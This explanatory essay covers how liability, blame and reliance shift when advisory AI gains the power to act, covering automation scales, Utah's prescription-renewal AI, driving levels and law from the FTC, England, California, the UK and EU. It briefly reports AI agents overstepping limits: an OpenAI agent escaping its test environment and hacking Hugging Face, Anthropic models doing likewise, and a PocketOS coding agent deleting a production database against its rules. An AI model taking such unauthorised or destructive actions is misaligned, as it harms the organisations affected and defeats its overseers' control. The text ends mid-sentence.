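# What changes in accountability when an advisory AI gains the ability to act

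## From recommending to executing

An advisory AI system affects the world only if a person acts on its output. An acting system changes things directly, whether or not a person is watching. Hospitals, banks, carmakers and software companies use AI in both ways, often with the same underlying technology. The move from advising to acting raises accountability questions about who pays when harm results, whose mistake it was, and how much people continue to rely on the system afterwards.

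Suppose an engineer at an online pharmacy tells a language model that her database has become slow. The model suggests a command that deletes a column which no program seems to use. She reads the command, perhaps tries it on a copy of the data, and then decides whether to run it. If the same model has a login to the live database, it responds to her request by writing the command, running it and reporting that the table is faster. But the column marked which medicines the warehouse has to pack with ice, so insulin is shipped warm and a customer falls ill.

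The engineer here is the user, who gives the system its immediate task. The pharmacy is the deployer, which put the system to work and gave it access. The developer, or maker, is the company that built the model or the product around it. The login is a permission, which determines what the system is technically able to do, regardless of its instructions. Even if the system had been told never to touch live data, the login would still have allowed it to.

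### Four stages and ten rungs

Research on this step is much older than language models. Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978) reviewed how people and computers could share the work of operating remote-controlled undersea vehicles that find and recover objects. It discussed supervisory control, in which a person sets the task and monitors the machine while a computer runs it from moment to moment. This suits remote work because the onboard computer makes the quick corrections, so delays in the operator's signals do little harm. The report also introduced the ten-level scale of automation that engineers still use.

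Two decades later, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) added in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* that automation differs in kind as well as in degree. They split a task into four stages, which the pharmacy's database illustrates. Gathering information is reading the table's layout and the log of slow queries. Analysing it is inferring that nothing uses the column. Choosing an action is deciding on deletion, when a less drastic repair might have worked. Carrying it out is running the command.

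A designer can automate each stage to a different degree. The advisory version of the pharmacy's system covers the first three and leaves the last to the engineer, while the acting version covers all four. Both versions make the same mistake in the analysis, but in the acting version it can reach the customer without the engineer writing a command. Parasuraman and colleagues stress that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. Here, the engineer who used to write commands now reads them, or reads reports about them.

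The ten-level scale describes who decides and who acts. On the lowest rung the computer gives no help, and on rungs 2 and 3 it lays out the options, first all of them and then a few. The rungs that matter most for accountability come next:

- Rung 4: the system suggests one action.
- Rung 5: it carries out that action if a person approves.
- Rung 6: it gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
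- Rung 7: it acts, then reports what it did.

On rung 8, the system reports only when someone asks, and on rung 9, only when its own rules call for a report. On rung 10, it acts without involving a person at all.

At rung 5, approval, the system may act only after a person says yes to that act. Supervision, in which the system acts by itself while a person watches and may stop it, starts at rung 6. A person can block the action on either rung, but the outcomes differ when that person is away. If the engineer is at lunch when the request comes up, a system that needs approval waits for her to return, while a supervised system deletes the column.

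The step from advising to acting is a series of smaller steps, and a company can stop at any of them. But placing these steps on a single scale makes every gain in automation look like a loss of human control. The pharmacy could let the model do everything unattended and still give it a login that can add columns but not delete them. The scale does not show this kind of pre-set limit, a technical bound that someone fixes before the system acts.

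### The rungs in medicine, trading, driving and code

All four fields have arrangements that fit the middle of the ladder. The table gives one illustration for each.

| Rung | Prescribing | Trading | Driving | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4: suggests | Software proposes a dose to the doctor | A screen proposes an order to the trader | Navigation proposes a lane | Code completion offers the next lines |
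| 5: acts if approved | Software sends a renewal once the doctor signs | The order goes out when the trader clicks | The car changes lane after the driver taps the indicator | An agent changes the shared code after the engineer says yes |
| 6: acts unless vetoed | The renewal goes out at a set hour unless the doctor objects | The order goes out after a countdown unless the trader cancels | The car announces a lane change and makes it unless the driver cancels | The change goes in after a waiting period unless a reviewer objects |
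| 7: acts, then reports | The renewal goes to the pharmacy and then appears in the record | An algorithm trades and lists its trades afterwards | The car changes lane and shows the move on its display | The agent changes the shared code and posts a summary |

Clinical decision support, meaning software that flags a drug interaction or proposes a diagnosis to a clinician, belongs on rung 4 or below. Brown and Yamoah (2026), in *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients*, place medical AI on a spectrum that runs from reference databases through decision support to systems whose output counts as final. They observe that accountability usually follows the decision-maker. A clinician who reviews and endorses an output remains accountable for it, but if nobody reviews the output, it becomes unclear who is accountable.

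Other systems fall between these because staff may act on their output without review when the clinic is busy or has nobody qualified to check it. A staff shortage can therefore move a system up the ladder without any change to its code. Brown and Yamoah cite Tanzania, where health programmes screen for tuberculosis with software that reads chest X-rays. Its main selling point is that it works where there is no radiologist, so staff may send a patient home on its classification alone. The software is designed only to analyse an image, and a person still sends the patient home, but there may be nobody on site qualified to dispute the classification.

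Utah has deliberately let an AI system move from recommending to executing. In January 2026 the state announced a programme in which a system from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for chronic conditions. It is the first such programme approved by a US state, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026). The system reviews a patient's prescription history and asks clinical questions, then sends the renewal straight to a pharmacy or passes a doubtful case to a doctor, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*. It handles about 190 common medicines, but not pain drugs, ADHD drugs or injectables.

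According to the health-industry organisation HLTH (2026), a clinician reviews the first 250 refills, then a 10 percent sample, and eventually there are only random audits. Accounts differ on what the 250 refers to. Becker's Hospital Review counts 250 prescriptions in each class of medicine, which would mean far more checking, while *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) counts the first 250 patients. Perrone (2026) reports in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* that in July 2026 human doctors were still reviewing every order and the company expected to move to full automation soon. Full review is rung 5 if the doctor checks each order before the pharmacy fills it, and random audits are rung 7 or 8.

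On a trading desk, a tool that points out a good price is advisory. A trading algorithm takes a broad instruction, say to buy a million shares before the market closes without pushing up the price, breaks it into thousands of small orders, and sets the timing and price of each. The trader decides on the purchase but sees hardly any of the orders before they reach the exchange.

Cars have a scale of their own, which runs from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (full automation). The standards body for vehicle engineers defines it in SAE's *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), and the US road safety agency gives a plain version in NHTSA's *Levels of Automation*. Three of the Levels matter most here:

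- At Level 2 the car steers and also controls its speed, continuously, and the driver remains fully responsible for the driving.
- At Level 3 the system does all the driving, and the driver has to be ready to take over when it asks.
- At Level 4 the system drives within a limited service area and needs no human driver there.

Mercedes has a Level 2 system that can take a car through city streets from start to destination, but the driver must still watch the road and keep hands on the wheel (DeMattia, *Mercedes Is Bringing Hands-Free Driving To Certain U.S. Highways In 2027*). Volkswagen has begun testing at Level 3 in Hefei, China, and aims for deliveries in 2027 (Lambert, 2026, *Volkswagen gets L3 autonomous driving test permit in China, eyes 2027*). Waymo's driverless cars are the usual example of Level 4, as in Božović (2026), *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation, what does it take to*.

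These Levels measure something different from the ten rungs. SAE defines each Level by the roles the design assigns to the driver and the system, regardless of what the driver actually does. A driver who stops watching the road while adaptive cruise control is on still has the driver's role and is neglecting it. A Level 2 car is therefore an acting system under supervision, even though the industry classifies it as driver assistance. Purely advisory devices, such as lane-departure warnings, fall outside SAE's scale. SAE also assigns the Level to whichever feature is engaged, so one car can pass through several Levels on a single trip, and after a crash investigators have to establish which feature was on.

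Code completion suggests the next few lines while a programmer types, and the lines enter the file only when she accepts them. A coding agent takes on a whole task, reading files, running commands and testing the result. Its rung depends on its permissions. An engineer may require it to ask before every command, or may let it commit changes, which means recording them in the project's shared code. Some companies release such changes to customers automatically. The same agent can run under either setting, so its rung may change from one task to the next.

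### What lies between output and effect

In the advisory version of the pharmacy's story, the engineer sees the command before anything happens and has a chance to stop it. She may use that chance badly, and whether people in her position catch errors is an empirical question, but her keypress leaves a trace. On rung 7, no human acts between the model's output and the deletion of the column. The remaining human acts all come earlier: someone granted the login, someone typed the request, and someone decided that no approval was necessary.

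An AI that can act also works faster and does more than one that only advises. An engineer who accepts a bad suggestion deletes one column. A model that wrongly assumes every inactive column is useless can delete columns from forty tables before the first customer complains. It will make the same mistake in each table, whereas forty engineers probably would not.

Bad advice does no harm if nobody follows it, but an action takes effect and can't always be undone. A deleted column may be recoverable from a backup, but spoiled insulin that has been delivered can't be made usable again. Speed makes this worse because people can only reverse what they have noticed, and an action that was reversible for an hour may have triggered others by the time anyone looks.

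### Who pays, whose error it was, and who still relies on the system

People use the word "accountability" for three things that can vary independently. Liability concerns who must pay or face punishment. Error attribution means establishing which person, component or decision caused the harm. Reliance is how much users continue to trust the system with their work. The pharmacy might compensate its customer within a week and never learn why the column vanished. Or its engineers might trace the deletion to a single line in a log and find that everyone involved had followed the rules. Their colleagues might switch the model off after one bad day, or keep it because it saves them hours, regardless of who paid.

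Someone claiming damages has to show that harm occurred, that a particular party was responsible for it, and that reasonable care would have prevented it. Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief on liability for AI agents, argues that these agents make all three harder to show. The law has several ways to deal with this.

Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take the care a prudent person would take against foreseeable harm. The engineer is negligent if she deletes a column of live medical data without checking what it is for. As Interface explains, the injured party generally has to prove the carelessness. When the AI runs the deletion itself, the customer's lawyer must look for carelessness further back, in the wording of the request or the decision to hand over a login with the power to delete. Interface also raises the question of whether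 the user should have written a clearer instruction or the developer should have built a system that copes with an unclear one.

Product liability is a maker's liability for harm caused by a defect in its product. It would apply if, for example, a defect made the product report columns as unused when they were in use, though legal systems differ on whether software counts as a product.

Strict liability makes a party liable for harm no matter how much care it took. Interface notes that it usually covers abnormally dangerous activities. If a legislature put unattended changes to medical databases in that class, the pharmacy would have to pay for any harm they caused, even if it had tested the model for months and kept perfect backups.

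An employer is liable for wrongs that its employees commit in the course of their work, so the pharmacy pays for its engineer's wrong even if its managers did nothing wrong themselves. This rule requires an employee to be at fault, and software is not an employee. When the model runs the command by itself, the rule therefore applies only if an employee was careless earlier.

Finally, a court can divide fault by percentage. Suppose the damages are $100,000 and a jury puts 60 percent of the fault on the pharmacy, 30 percent on the maker and 10 percent on the customer, who used insulin from a parcel that was plainly warm. If each party pays only its own share, the pharmacy owes $60,000, the maker owes $30,000 and the customer bears the remaining $10,000. If the engineer had read the command and run it herself, the maker could easily argue for a smaller share, because a trained person would have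 decided whether to run it.

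## The view that whoever puts the system to work answers for it

On one view, the step from advising to acting changes little in law, because an AI system is a tool with no will of its own. Somebody chose it, instructed it and gave it access, and courts already hold people liable for what they do with their tools. When the pharmacy's customer sues over the warm insulin, their lawyer can start with the company that gave a model the power to delete live data. The pharmacy does not help its case by pointing out that the model wrote and ran the command unaided.

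The chairman of a US regulator, a panel of English lawyers and the California legislature have each taken a version of this view. All refuse to let a company blame the AI itself, but they differ on how much responsibility the developer shares with the deployer.

### Ferguson's argument about tools

Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that he promised at a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September 2026 to keep resisting "this anthropomorphizing of these tools". Ferguson argued that when someone tells a tool to do something and the tool does it, nobody asks what to do about the tool. He also said that AI companies had claimed their systems slipped out of human control, but that audit trails, the logs of instructions and actions, later showed the systems following instructions.

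The question had become urgent that summer, when an OpenAI agent escaped its closed test environment during a security test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Penningtons' *AI liability enters the real world*, the agent was pursuing the objective OpenAI had assigned it. OpenAI was the developer, deployer and user, so it had no customer to share the blame with. Within a week of Ferguson's remarks, news outlets reported that the FTC had opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Zweifel-Keegan notes in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* that Ferguson wants to use the agency's existing powers, and would consider new ones only if product liability and consumer protection law proved insufficient.

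He would hold companies that merely supply a tool liable in fewer cases than the Austin remarks might suggest. Exactly two years earlier, when he was a commissioner but not yet chairman, Ferguson dissented from the FTC's case against Rytr, an AI writing service that could generate consumer reviews. He objected to punishing a provider just because customers could use its product to deceive people. If a product has both lawful and unlawful uses, he argued, the provider breaks the law only when it knows, or has reason to know, that the recipient will use it unlawfully. But in the same dissent he supported the FTC's case against DoNotPay, a company accused of deceiving consumers about what its AI could do. The FTC set the Rytr order aside in December 2025, after he had become chairman.

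On this reasoning, the maker of the pharmacy's model would not be liable merely because the model can delete columns. The maker would be more likely to be liable if it had advertised the model as safe to run unsupervised on live medical data.

The claim about audit trails is weaker, because an acting system can also break its instructions. In Brinsa's counterexample, a coding agent at the software company PocketOS used a credential it could reach to delete a production database, against its written safety rules. Ferguson's argument works better if it rests on what the system could access. A company may be able to prove that it told the system never to delete anything, but it will find it harder to explain why the system was able to delete the database.

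### The knife and the child

In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of lawyers and academics under the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, published *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a legal statement drafted by Lavy, Munden and colleagues. It deals with harm that nobody intended. The statement does not bind any court, but very few cases have reached the courts so far, so judges have little else to guide them.

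This view starts from the premise that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot itself be liable, so any liability has to fall on the people and companies involved with it. If two parties have a contract, it usually settles how they share the loss. Otherwise, the main route to compensation is a negligence claim. The pharmacy's customer, for example, has no contract with the model's maker and would have to show that the maker owed a duty of care and breached it.

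The taskforce then considers the argument that the AI's own conduct relieves the humans of liability. English courts sometimes excuse a careless person because somebody else's free decision came between the carelessness and the harm. Lawyers call this breaking the chain of causation. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) gives the taskforce's example of a knife manufacturer, who surely knows that some buyers will misuse knives but is not generally liable for a stabbing, because the criminal chose to commit it. Similarly, a developer is unlikely to be liable when a criminal misuses its AI, unless the system was obviously dangerous or the developer could and should have prevented the misuse.

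Mandagere (2026) explains in *You could be liable for not using AI* that the taskforce compares the AI to a child, rather than to a criminal whose intervening act might relieve the deployer of liability. Courts do not usually let an adult escape liability because a child's act intervened, even if the child acted deliberately. The taskforce therefore considers it highly likely that a developer or deployer, or both, would be liable for harm from an AI acting autonomously, "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable".

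I find this a better argument than Ferguson's, because it does not depend on the system having followed orders.

In this comparison, the system may do something like choosing, but an adult is still responsible. The comparison also makes autonomy a reason for more liability. According to Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*, the more a system can do without human input, the more likely an English court would be to hold its developer liable.

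Even so, the taskforce expects most claims to be made against those closest to the system's use. A foundation model, a general-purpose model on which other companies build products, has so many uses that a claimant may struggle to show that its developer should have foreseen a particular one. A claim against a careless user or the developer of a narrow application is easier to make. Matthew Lavy, who led the drafting, told the Law Gazette that in the real world there is "someone who has decided to deploy AI for the purpose", and that this decision is usually the cause of the harm.

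### California's statute

California has written part of this view into law. The California Legislature's *Civil Code section 1714.46* bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI from arguing in court that it "autonomously caused the harm". The bill that added the section, AB 316, passed its final Assembly vote 78 to 0 and became law on 13 October 2025 (LegiScan, *CA AB316*, 2025).

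The statute removes only one defence, and defendants may still present evidence on causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. The pharmacy could not argue to a California jury that the model acted on its own, but it could argue that nobody would have expected the deletion, or that the maker deserves most of the blame. The customer would still have to prove negligence, under a rule that the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill lists as existing law.

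The law firm Baker Botts thinks that courts would probably have reached the same result without AB 316. That supports the claim that existing law was adequate, but it also means that the statute does little for a claimant who cannot find any carelessness. The statute also does not distinguish advice from action. Its definition of AI covers systems with varying levels of autonomy whose outputs can influence "physical or virtual environments", so both versions of the pharmacy's model fall under it.

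### Contracts made by programs

Contract law dealt with software that acts long before language models. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999 is a model law that almost every US state has adopted. It defines an electronic agent as a program or other automated means that someone uses to start an action or respond to a message without human review. Under section 14, a program can form a contract with a person or with another program. Two programs can do so even if no individual knew what the programs were doing or saw the terms.

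The drafters explained in their official commentary that a program is a tool of the person who uses it, and that this person is generally responsible for the results because the tool has no volition of its own. A shop whose software accepts an order at three in the morning therefore cannot cancel the sale by arguing that its staff were asleep. The drafters had in mind programs that stay within their preset programming. They foresaw that AI might one day produce agents that learn from experience, and left it to the courts to adapt the definition.

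English judges reached a similar position with much simpler machines. In *Thornton v Shoe Lane Parking* (1971), a motorist entered a car park using an automatic ticket machine. The Solicitors Journal explains that the contract was between the motorist and the operator, and the machine was only the means of making it. The Singapore Court of Appeal later applied contract law to trades between algorithms in *Quoine v B2C2*. Whittaker writes in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that the UK taskforce left AI contract formation out of its statement.

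Suppose a pharmacy lets an AI agent order supplies, and the agent buys 10,000 ice packs when the warehouse needs 1,000. The supplier saw an ordinary order and had no way of knowing how many the pharmacy wanted. The pharmacy could have capped the size of orders, so it makes sense for the pharmacy to bear the loss.

The same rule is harsher on a consumer, who may understand the system less than anyone else involved. Visa and OpenAI have announced a partnership to build personal agents that make purchases, and Schneier (2026), in *AI and Liability*, asks whether Visa will take responsibility when such an agent buys something the consumer does not want. If the consumer counts as the one who put the agent to work, the shop can insist on payment. Visa could promise refunds, but that would be a commercial decision.

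### Liability for advice alone

Companies can already be liable for AI that only gives information. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a passenger asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot wrongly told him that he could buy a ticket and claim the reduction afterwards, and the airline refused to pay. A tribunal in British Columbia took the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It rejected this and found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. The correct rule was elsewhere on the airline's website, but the tribunal saw no reason a customer should have to check one page against another.

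A German court went further in June 2026, when it held Google liable for the AI summaries above its search results. Google had argued that users can check the information themselves and generally know not to trust AI blindly. Schneier reports that the court rejected both defences and described the summaries as "above all an expression of Google's business activities". The ruling made Google answer for statements about anything its users might search for, not just for information a company already knows, such as an airline's own fares.

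Schneier also gives an economic argument for treating these companies like employers. If a business is liable for the mistakes of its human writers but not for those of its AI, it has a reason to replace the writers even when the AI is worse. The same argument applies to systems that act. A pharmacy that had to pay for its engineers' deletions but not its model's would save money by replacing the engineers with the model.

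An English hospital trust owes its patients a duty that it cannot pass on to a contractor. According to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, the taskforce concludes that a trust deploying a diagnostic tool it bought from someone else could be liable for a fault in the tool, even if the trust took all reasonable steps to keep patients safe. The trust would then have to ask the tool's developer to contribute to the compensation.

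### What acting adds

If advice can already create liability, the main change when an AI acts is that the company loses a defence. A company that only gives advice can argue that the reader should have checked it. *Moffatt* and the German ruling show that this argument may fail when the reader is a member of the public, but it is stronger when checking is the reader's job. The UK taskforce thinks a professional who does not oversee an AI's output at all is likely to be negligent. It also thinks the developer of a tool for reading medical scans may owe patients a duty if the developer should have known that radiologists would struggle to detect the tool's errors. Whether the developer is liable therefore depends partly on whether a competent reader could have caught the mistake.

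When the pharmacy's system can run commands itself, its maker can no longer say that a trained engineer read the command and ran it anyway. The maker can still say that the pharmacy chose to run the system without requiring approval, but then it is objecting to how the pharmacy set the system up.

Part of the old defence survives when a person supervises the system. The taskforce cites failure to intervene when errors first emerge as an example of contributory negligence, which reduces a claimant's damages. If the pharmacy sued the maker for its own losses, the maker could argue that an engineer was watching and should have stopped the deletions after the first table. The strength of that argument depends on how much time she had to stop them.

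An AI's ability to act also causes trouble for laws that require intent. If a model suggests a way into someone else's computer and a person uses it, a prosecutor can point to what that person meant to do. If an agent breaks in while pursuing a harmless goal, perhaps nobody meant it to. The law professor Paul Ohm raised this problem at a US Senate hearing the week after Ferguson's speech. According to Zweifel-Keegan, Ohm thinks the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US hacking law, fits agents poorly because it requires a person to access a computer intentionally. Ohm agrees with Ferguson that agents are not independent of their creators. But a company can be responsible for an agent without having intended what it did, so here the ability to act does change the legal result.

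### When the deployer could not have known

The hardest objection to this view is that a deployer may be unable to foresee what its system will do. The pharmacy did not build the model and cannot inspect it to find out what it will do next. The Solicitors Journal asks what reasonable care could mean for a system whose behaviour the deployer cannot really predict. The taskforce's own test makes an exception for unforeseeable acts, and Mandagere notes that a negligence claim may fail if a reasonable programmer would have found the failure difficult to predict. A deployer might therefore do better in court if it understood its system less.

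Supporters of this view reply that the deployer only has to foresee the kind of thing that might go wrong. The pharmacy knew that language models make mistakes and that a login with the power to delete allows a mistake to destroy data, even if it could not have known that the model would misjudge this column on this afternoon. It could have issued a read-only login, tried the model on a copy of the database, or required approval for deletions. People at the pharmacy were careful or careless when they chose the model's access and limits, before the model did anything. The model's unpredictability then counts against the deployer, because it is a reason to grant less access.

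A court can examine such choices without understanding the model's internal workings. Mandagere says it would often need to consider which AI the defendant deployed, how the defendant tested it, whether the defendant took reasonable steps to select a model, and whether using AI was reasonable at all. A claim can succeed even if records are missing. English courts may judge a claimant's evidence generously when the defendant's breach made the facts hard to prove, and the taskforce suggests extending this to developers that should have recorded a system's inputs but did not. Experts could also rerun the system with different inputs or safeguards to see whether the harm would still have occurred.

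This reply works well for the pharmacy because the model did not need the power to delete. It is less convincing when a system needs the dangerous permission to do its job. Utah's prescription programme, for example, cannot renew prescriptions unless it can send them to a pharmacy. Its operators can exclude risky drugs and check samples, but the system could still wrongly renew a permitted drug while staying within every limit they had set. A claimant would have to show that the testing was inadequate or that the available evidence did not justify running the system at all, which is much harder than showing that a login was unnecessary.

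The reply also depends on the deployer knowing what it is choosing. Brinsa imagines an employee who asks an agent for help with a customer's complaint and wants only a draft. The employer has connected the agent to customer records and outgoing email, and the application's developer has set it to send messages without confirmation. If the agent emails private information to the customer, it does so through access the employer chose, but the developer's setting made that access dangerous, and a small company may never have learned that the setting existed.

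A deployer may choose a suitable model, test it properly and restrict its access, and the model may still injure someone. In England, strict liability for defective products does not generally cover pure software, so if nobody was careless and no contract or special duty applies, the injured person bears the loss. Lavy acknowledged this gap when he presented the taskforce's statement.

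## The view that liability should pass to the maker

A second group of lawyers, philosophers and legislators would make the developer liable, so that an injured customer does not bear the loss when nobody was careless. Some of them argue that responsibility should follow control, and that the developer has most of the control once a system both chooses and performs an act. Others start from cases in which nobody is legally at fault, because everyone took reasonable care or nobody had the intention that a law requires.

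### Control over the act

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the law should put the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. When a model only suggests a command, that may well be the engineer, who can find out what a column is for in a few minutes. When the model runs the command itself, the cheapest precaution may be to build a model that checks which programs read a column before deleting it. Only the developer can make that change for every customer at once. The developer can also learn of the problem from the first pharmacy that complains, so that ten thousand pharmacies don't each have to discover it for themselves.

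The developer may also be able to stop a system everywhere it runs. In July 2026 two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers to be able to shut a model down immediately, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026).

But as Eastland (2026) notes in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, both the developer and the user who deploys a model shape its behaviour, which makes it harder to say who is responsible. The developer determines how likely the model is to delete a useful column, but the model can only delete an important one if the pharmacy gives it access.

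The argument that makers should be liable because they control the system is most convincing when one company decides both how the system is built and where it is used. The maker of a self-driving car chooses the software, the sensors and the roads where the system will engage. Some makers of autonomous diagnostic tools, which examine specified patients for a specified disease, already accept liability for their products' errors. A developer that sells a general-purpose model to thousands of businesses has much less control over what each business connects it to.

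### Matthias and the responsibility gap

The argument that sometimes no one is at fault for what a machine does is older than today's AI agents. The philosopher Andreas Matthias made it in *The responsibility gap* (2004), a paper about machines that learn. He starts from the common view that people are morally responsible for what happens only if they had enough control over it, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose differently.

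Ordinary machines satisfy this condition fairly well. The manufacturer specifies how the machine behaves, and an operator who understands the specification decides when to use it. If someone gets hurt, the operator is responsible if the machine worked as specified, and the manufacturer is responsible if it didn't. Sometimes neither did anything wrong, and people accept the harm as an accident.

A learning machine changes its own rules as it operates, so the manufacturer can no longer tell the operator exactly what it will do. Matthias works through several techniques to show how control slips away:

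- In an expert system, a program built from written rules, an engineer can read the rule that went wrong and correct it.
- In a neural network, what the system has learned is spread over many numerical weights. An engineer can test the network but cannot read its rules.
- In reinforcement learning, a system improves by trial and error. It has to try actions whose results it does not know, so some mistakes are part of the method.
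- In genetic programming, a process of variation and selection produces the final program, and no human writes it.

By the end of this list, the programmer sets up a process instead of writing instructions. In one of Matthias's examples, a lift learns its passengers' habits and strands a business executive on a high floor, costing him money. The programmer did not choose this behaviour, and the building's owner could not have predicted it.

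Matthias concludes that for a growing class of machine actions, nobody has enough control to be responsible. He argues that blaming the programmer or the operator would be unjust and giving up such machines is unrealistic, so society faces a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot close. He does not conclude that makers should pay, but supporters of developer liability do. They argue that if nobody deserves the blame, the law can still assign the cost, and there are reasons to assign it to the maker.

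His premise about learning on the job doesn't fully fit many current systems, because a developer usually fixes a language model's weights before release and can therefore test the same model its customers will use. His point about unreadable rules fits better. Nobody at the pharmacy or the developer wrote a rule that inactive columns are useless, and nobody could have found one by reading the weights.

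### When a law requires intent

In making this argument, Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, warns that an agent might do something that would be a crime if a person did it, without anyone being liable (reported in Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*).

This became a practical problem in 2026. OpenAI's agent entered another organisation's systems during a test, and *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?* (Stan, 2026) describes Anthropic's models doing the same. Paul Ohm, the law professor who questioned whether US hacking law fits agents, told a Senate hearing that replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the published accounts of the OpenAI incident would make them read like a criminal indictment with a confession in it.

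Prosecutors cannot make that substitution. Under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, they must show that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, points out that nobody at the AI companies told the agents to hack anyone. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the cybersecurity unit in the Justice Department's computer crime section, told Johnson that he would not look to a charge under the present statute. The employees did not plan a break-in. The model planned it and carried it out, but a court cannot convict the model because it is not a person.

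The privacy and cybersecurity lawyer Elimu Kajunju disagrees. He told Johnson that only the first company to suffer such an incident could say it did not know what its agents might do, because after several incidents every developer knows. This makes knowledge easier to prove, though a prosecutor would still have to persuade a court that knowing that agents sometimes break in amounts to knowing about the particular break-in being prosecuted. A company that runs a thousand tests a day may know that one will probably go wrong without knowing which.

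### Replies to the gap

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin propose judging AI by objective standards of conduct, which compare an actor's behavior with that of a reasonable person, regardless of intent. The people and companies that design and use the system would be responsible for meeting those standards. If a chatbot invents a damaging story about someone, for example, a court could consider whether the company took reasonable steps to reduce that risk, without having to decide whether the chatbot meant harm.

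This is a good answer for civil claims, where negligence already works that way. It is weaker for crimes, because a court cannot ignore the word "intentionally" in a statute, so Congress would have to change the law. It also leaves a loss uncompensated when everyone met the objective standard, unless lawmakers choose strict liability.

In *Liability for AI Agents* (2025), Maarten Herbosch responds to the claim about unpredictability by arguing that an agent's unpredictable behaviour does not rule out ordinary negligence or causation. Like supporters of the first view, he thinks it is enough that the defendant should have foreseen a risk of that general sort.

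Herbosch's reply seriously weakens Matthias's conclusion if it is read as a claim about compensation. Matthias requires control over the particular act, while negligence requires care about a class of acts, which is much easier to meet. The developer of the pharmacy's model could foresee deletions in general, though not this one. The remaining gap is smaller and consists of harms that occur despite reasonable care.

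Compensation may also leave some people dissatisfied. John Danaher argued in *Robots, law and the retribution gap* (2016) that people who suffer harm look for someone to punish, and that when a robot causes the harm, there may be nobody who deserves punishment. Even if the developer pays the customer's hospital bill, the customer may still want someone to be punished.

### Self-driving cars in Britain

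The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 moves some responsibility from the person in the driver's seat to a company. The government can authorise a car as self-driving only if the car can travel safely and legally without a person controlling it or watching the road in order to intervene. The safety principles used in that decision must aim for self-driving cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. A Level 2 car does not qualify because its driver has to supervise it.

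Every authorised car must have an authorised self-driving entity, typically the manufacturer or the developer of the driving software. This company must have a good reputation and enough money to meet its obligations, and must make sure the car continues to pass the self-driving test. If the car starts running red lights, the regulator can demand changes, fine the company or withdraw the authorisation. The company commits a crime if it gives the regulator false safety information or withholds information it should disclose, and its senior managers can be guilty too.

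The person in the driver's seat becomes the "user-in-charge" while the self-driving feature is on. She could take control but is not driving. If the car speeds or drives dangerously, she cannot be prosecuted for it. She still has other duties, such as insuring the car and making sure children wear seat belts.

Her immunity can end when the car asks her to take over, which the Act calls a transition demand. Suppose the car is approaching roadworks that it cannot handle:

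1. It signals the demand in a way that she can perceive, and gives her a set period to respond.
2. During that period she keeps her immunity, unless she takes control sooner.
3. When the period ends, she becomes responsible for the driving, even if she has not touched the wheel.
4. If she has not responded, the car must still be able to deal with the situation safely, for example by stopping.

The Act requires enough time for her to take over safely, so a company cannot escape responsibility by handing her control a second before a crash. Experiments on drivers can test whether people are able to regain control in the time they get.

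Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, when a car causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer compensates the victim. An injured cyclist, for example, does not have to wait for a decision about whether the manufacturer was at fault. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, which may be the manufacturer. This leaves the difficult argument about software to two companies that can afford experts.

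The Act replaces the driver's criminal liability with regulation of the company, so a car can drive in a way that would be a serious offence for a human without anyone, including the company, being convicted for it. In the United States, by contrast, the jury in *Benavides v. Tesla* had to divide blame between a driver and the maker of a driver-assistance system.

The Act received royal assent in May 2024, but most of the scheme depends on further regulations. In June 2025 the government said it would bring forward pilots of driverless taxi and bus services to spring 2026, and that the full Act would be in force in the second half of 2027.

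### Software as a product in the EU

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive covers a much wider range of systems. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, while the 1985 directive continues to govern older ones. Member states must write the new directive into national law by that date.

The Directive settles an old dispute by defining software, including AI, as a product, whether it comes inside a machine, as a download or over the internet. A developer is strictly liable if its product is defective and causes a covered type of harm.

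A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. A court deciding this can consider how the product's ability to learn after release affects its safety. A developer that still controls the software through updates can also be liable for a defect that an update introduced, or for failing to supply an update needed for safety. The old rules focused on the moment a product left the factory.

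The injured person still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. That would be close to impossible if the developer kept all the evidence, so the Directive helps in two ways. First, once a claimant has presented enough facts to make the claim plausible, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. Second, the court must presume that the product was defective in any of these situations:

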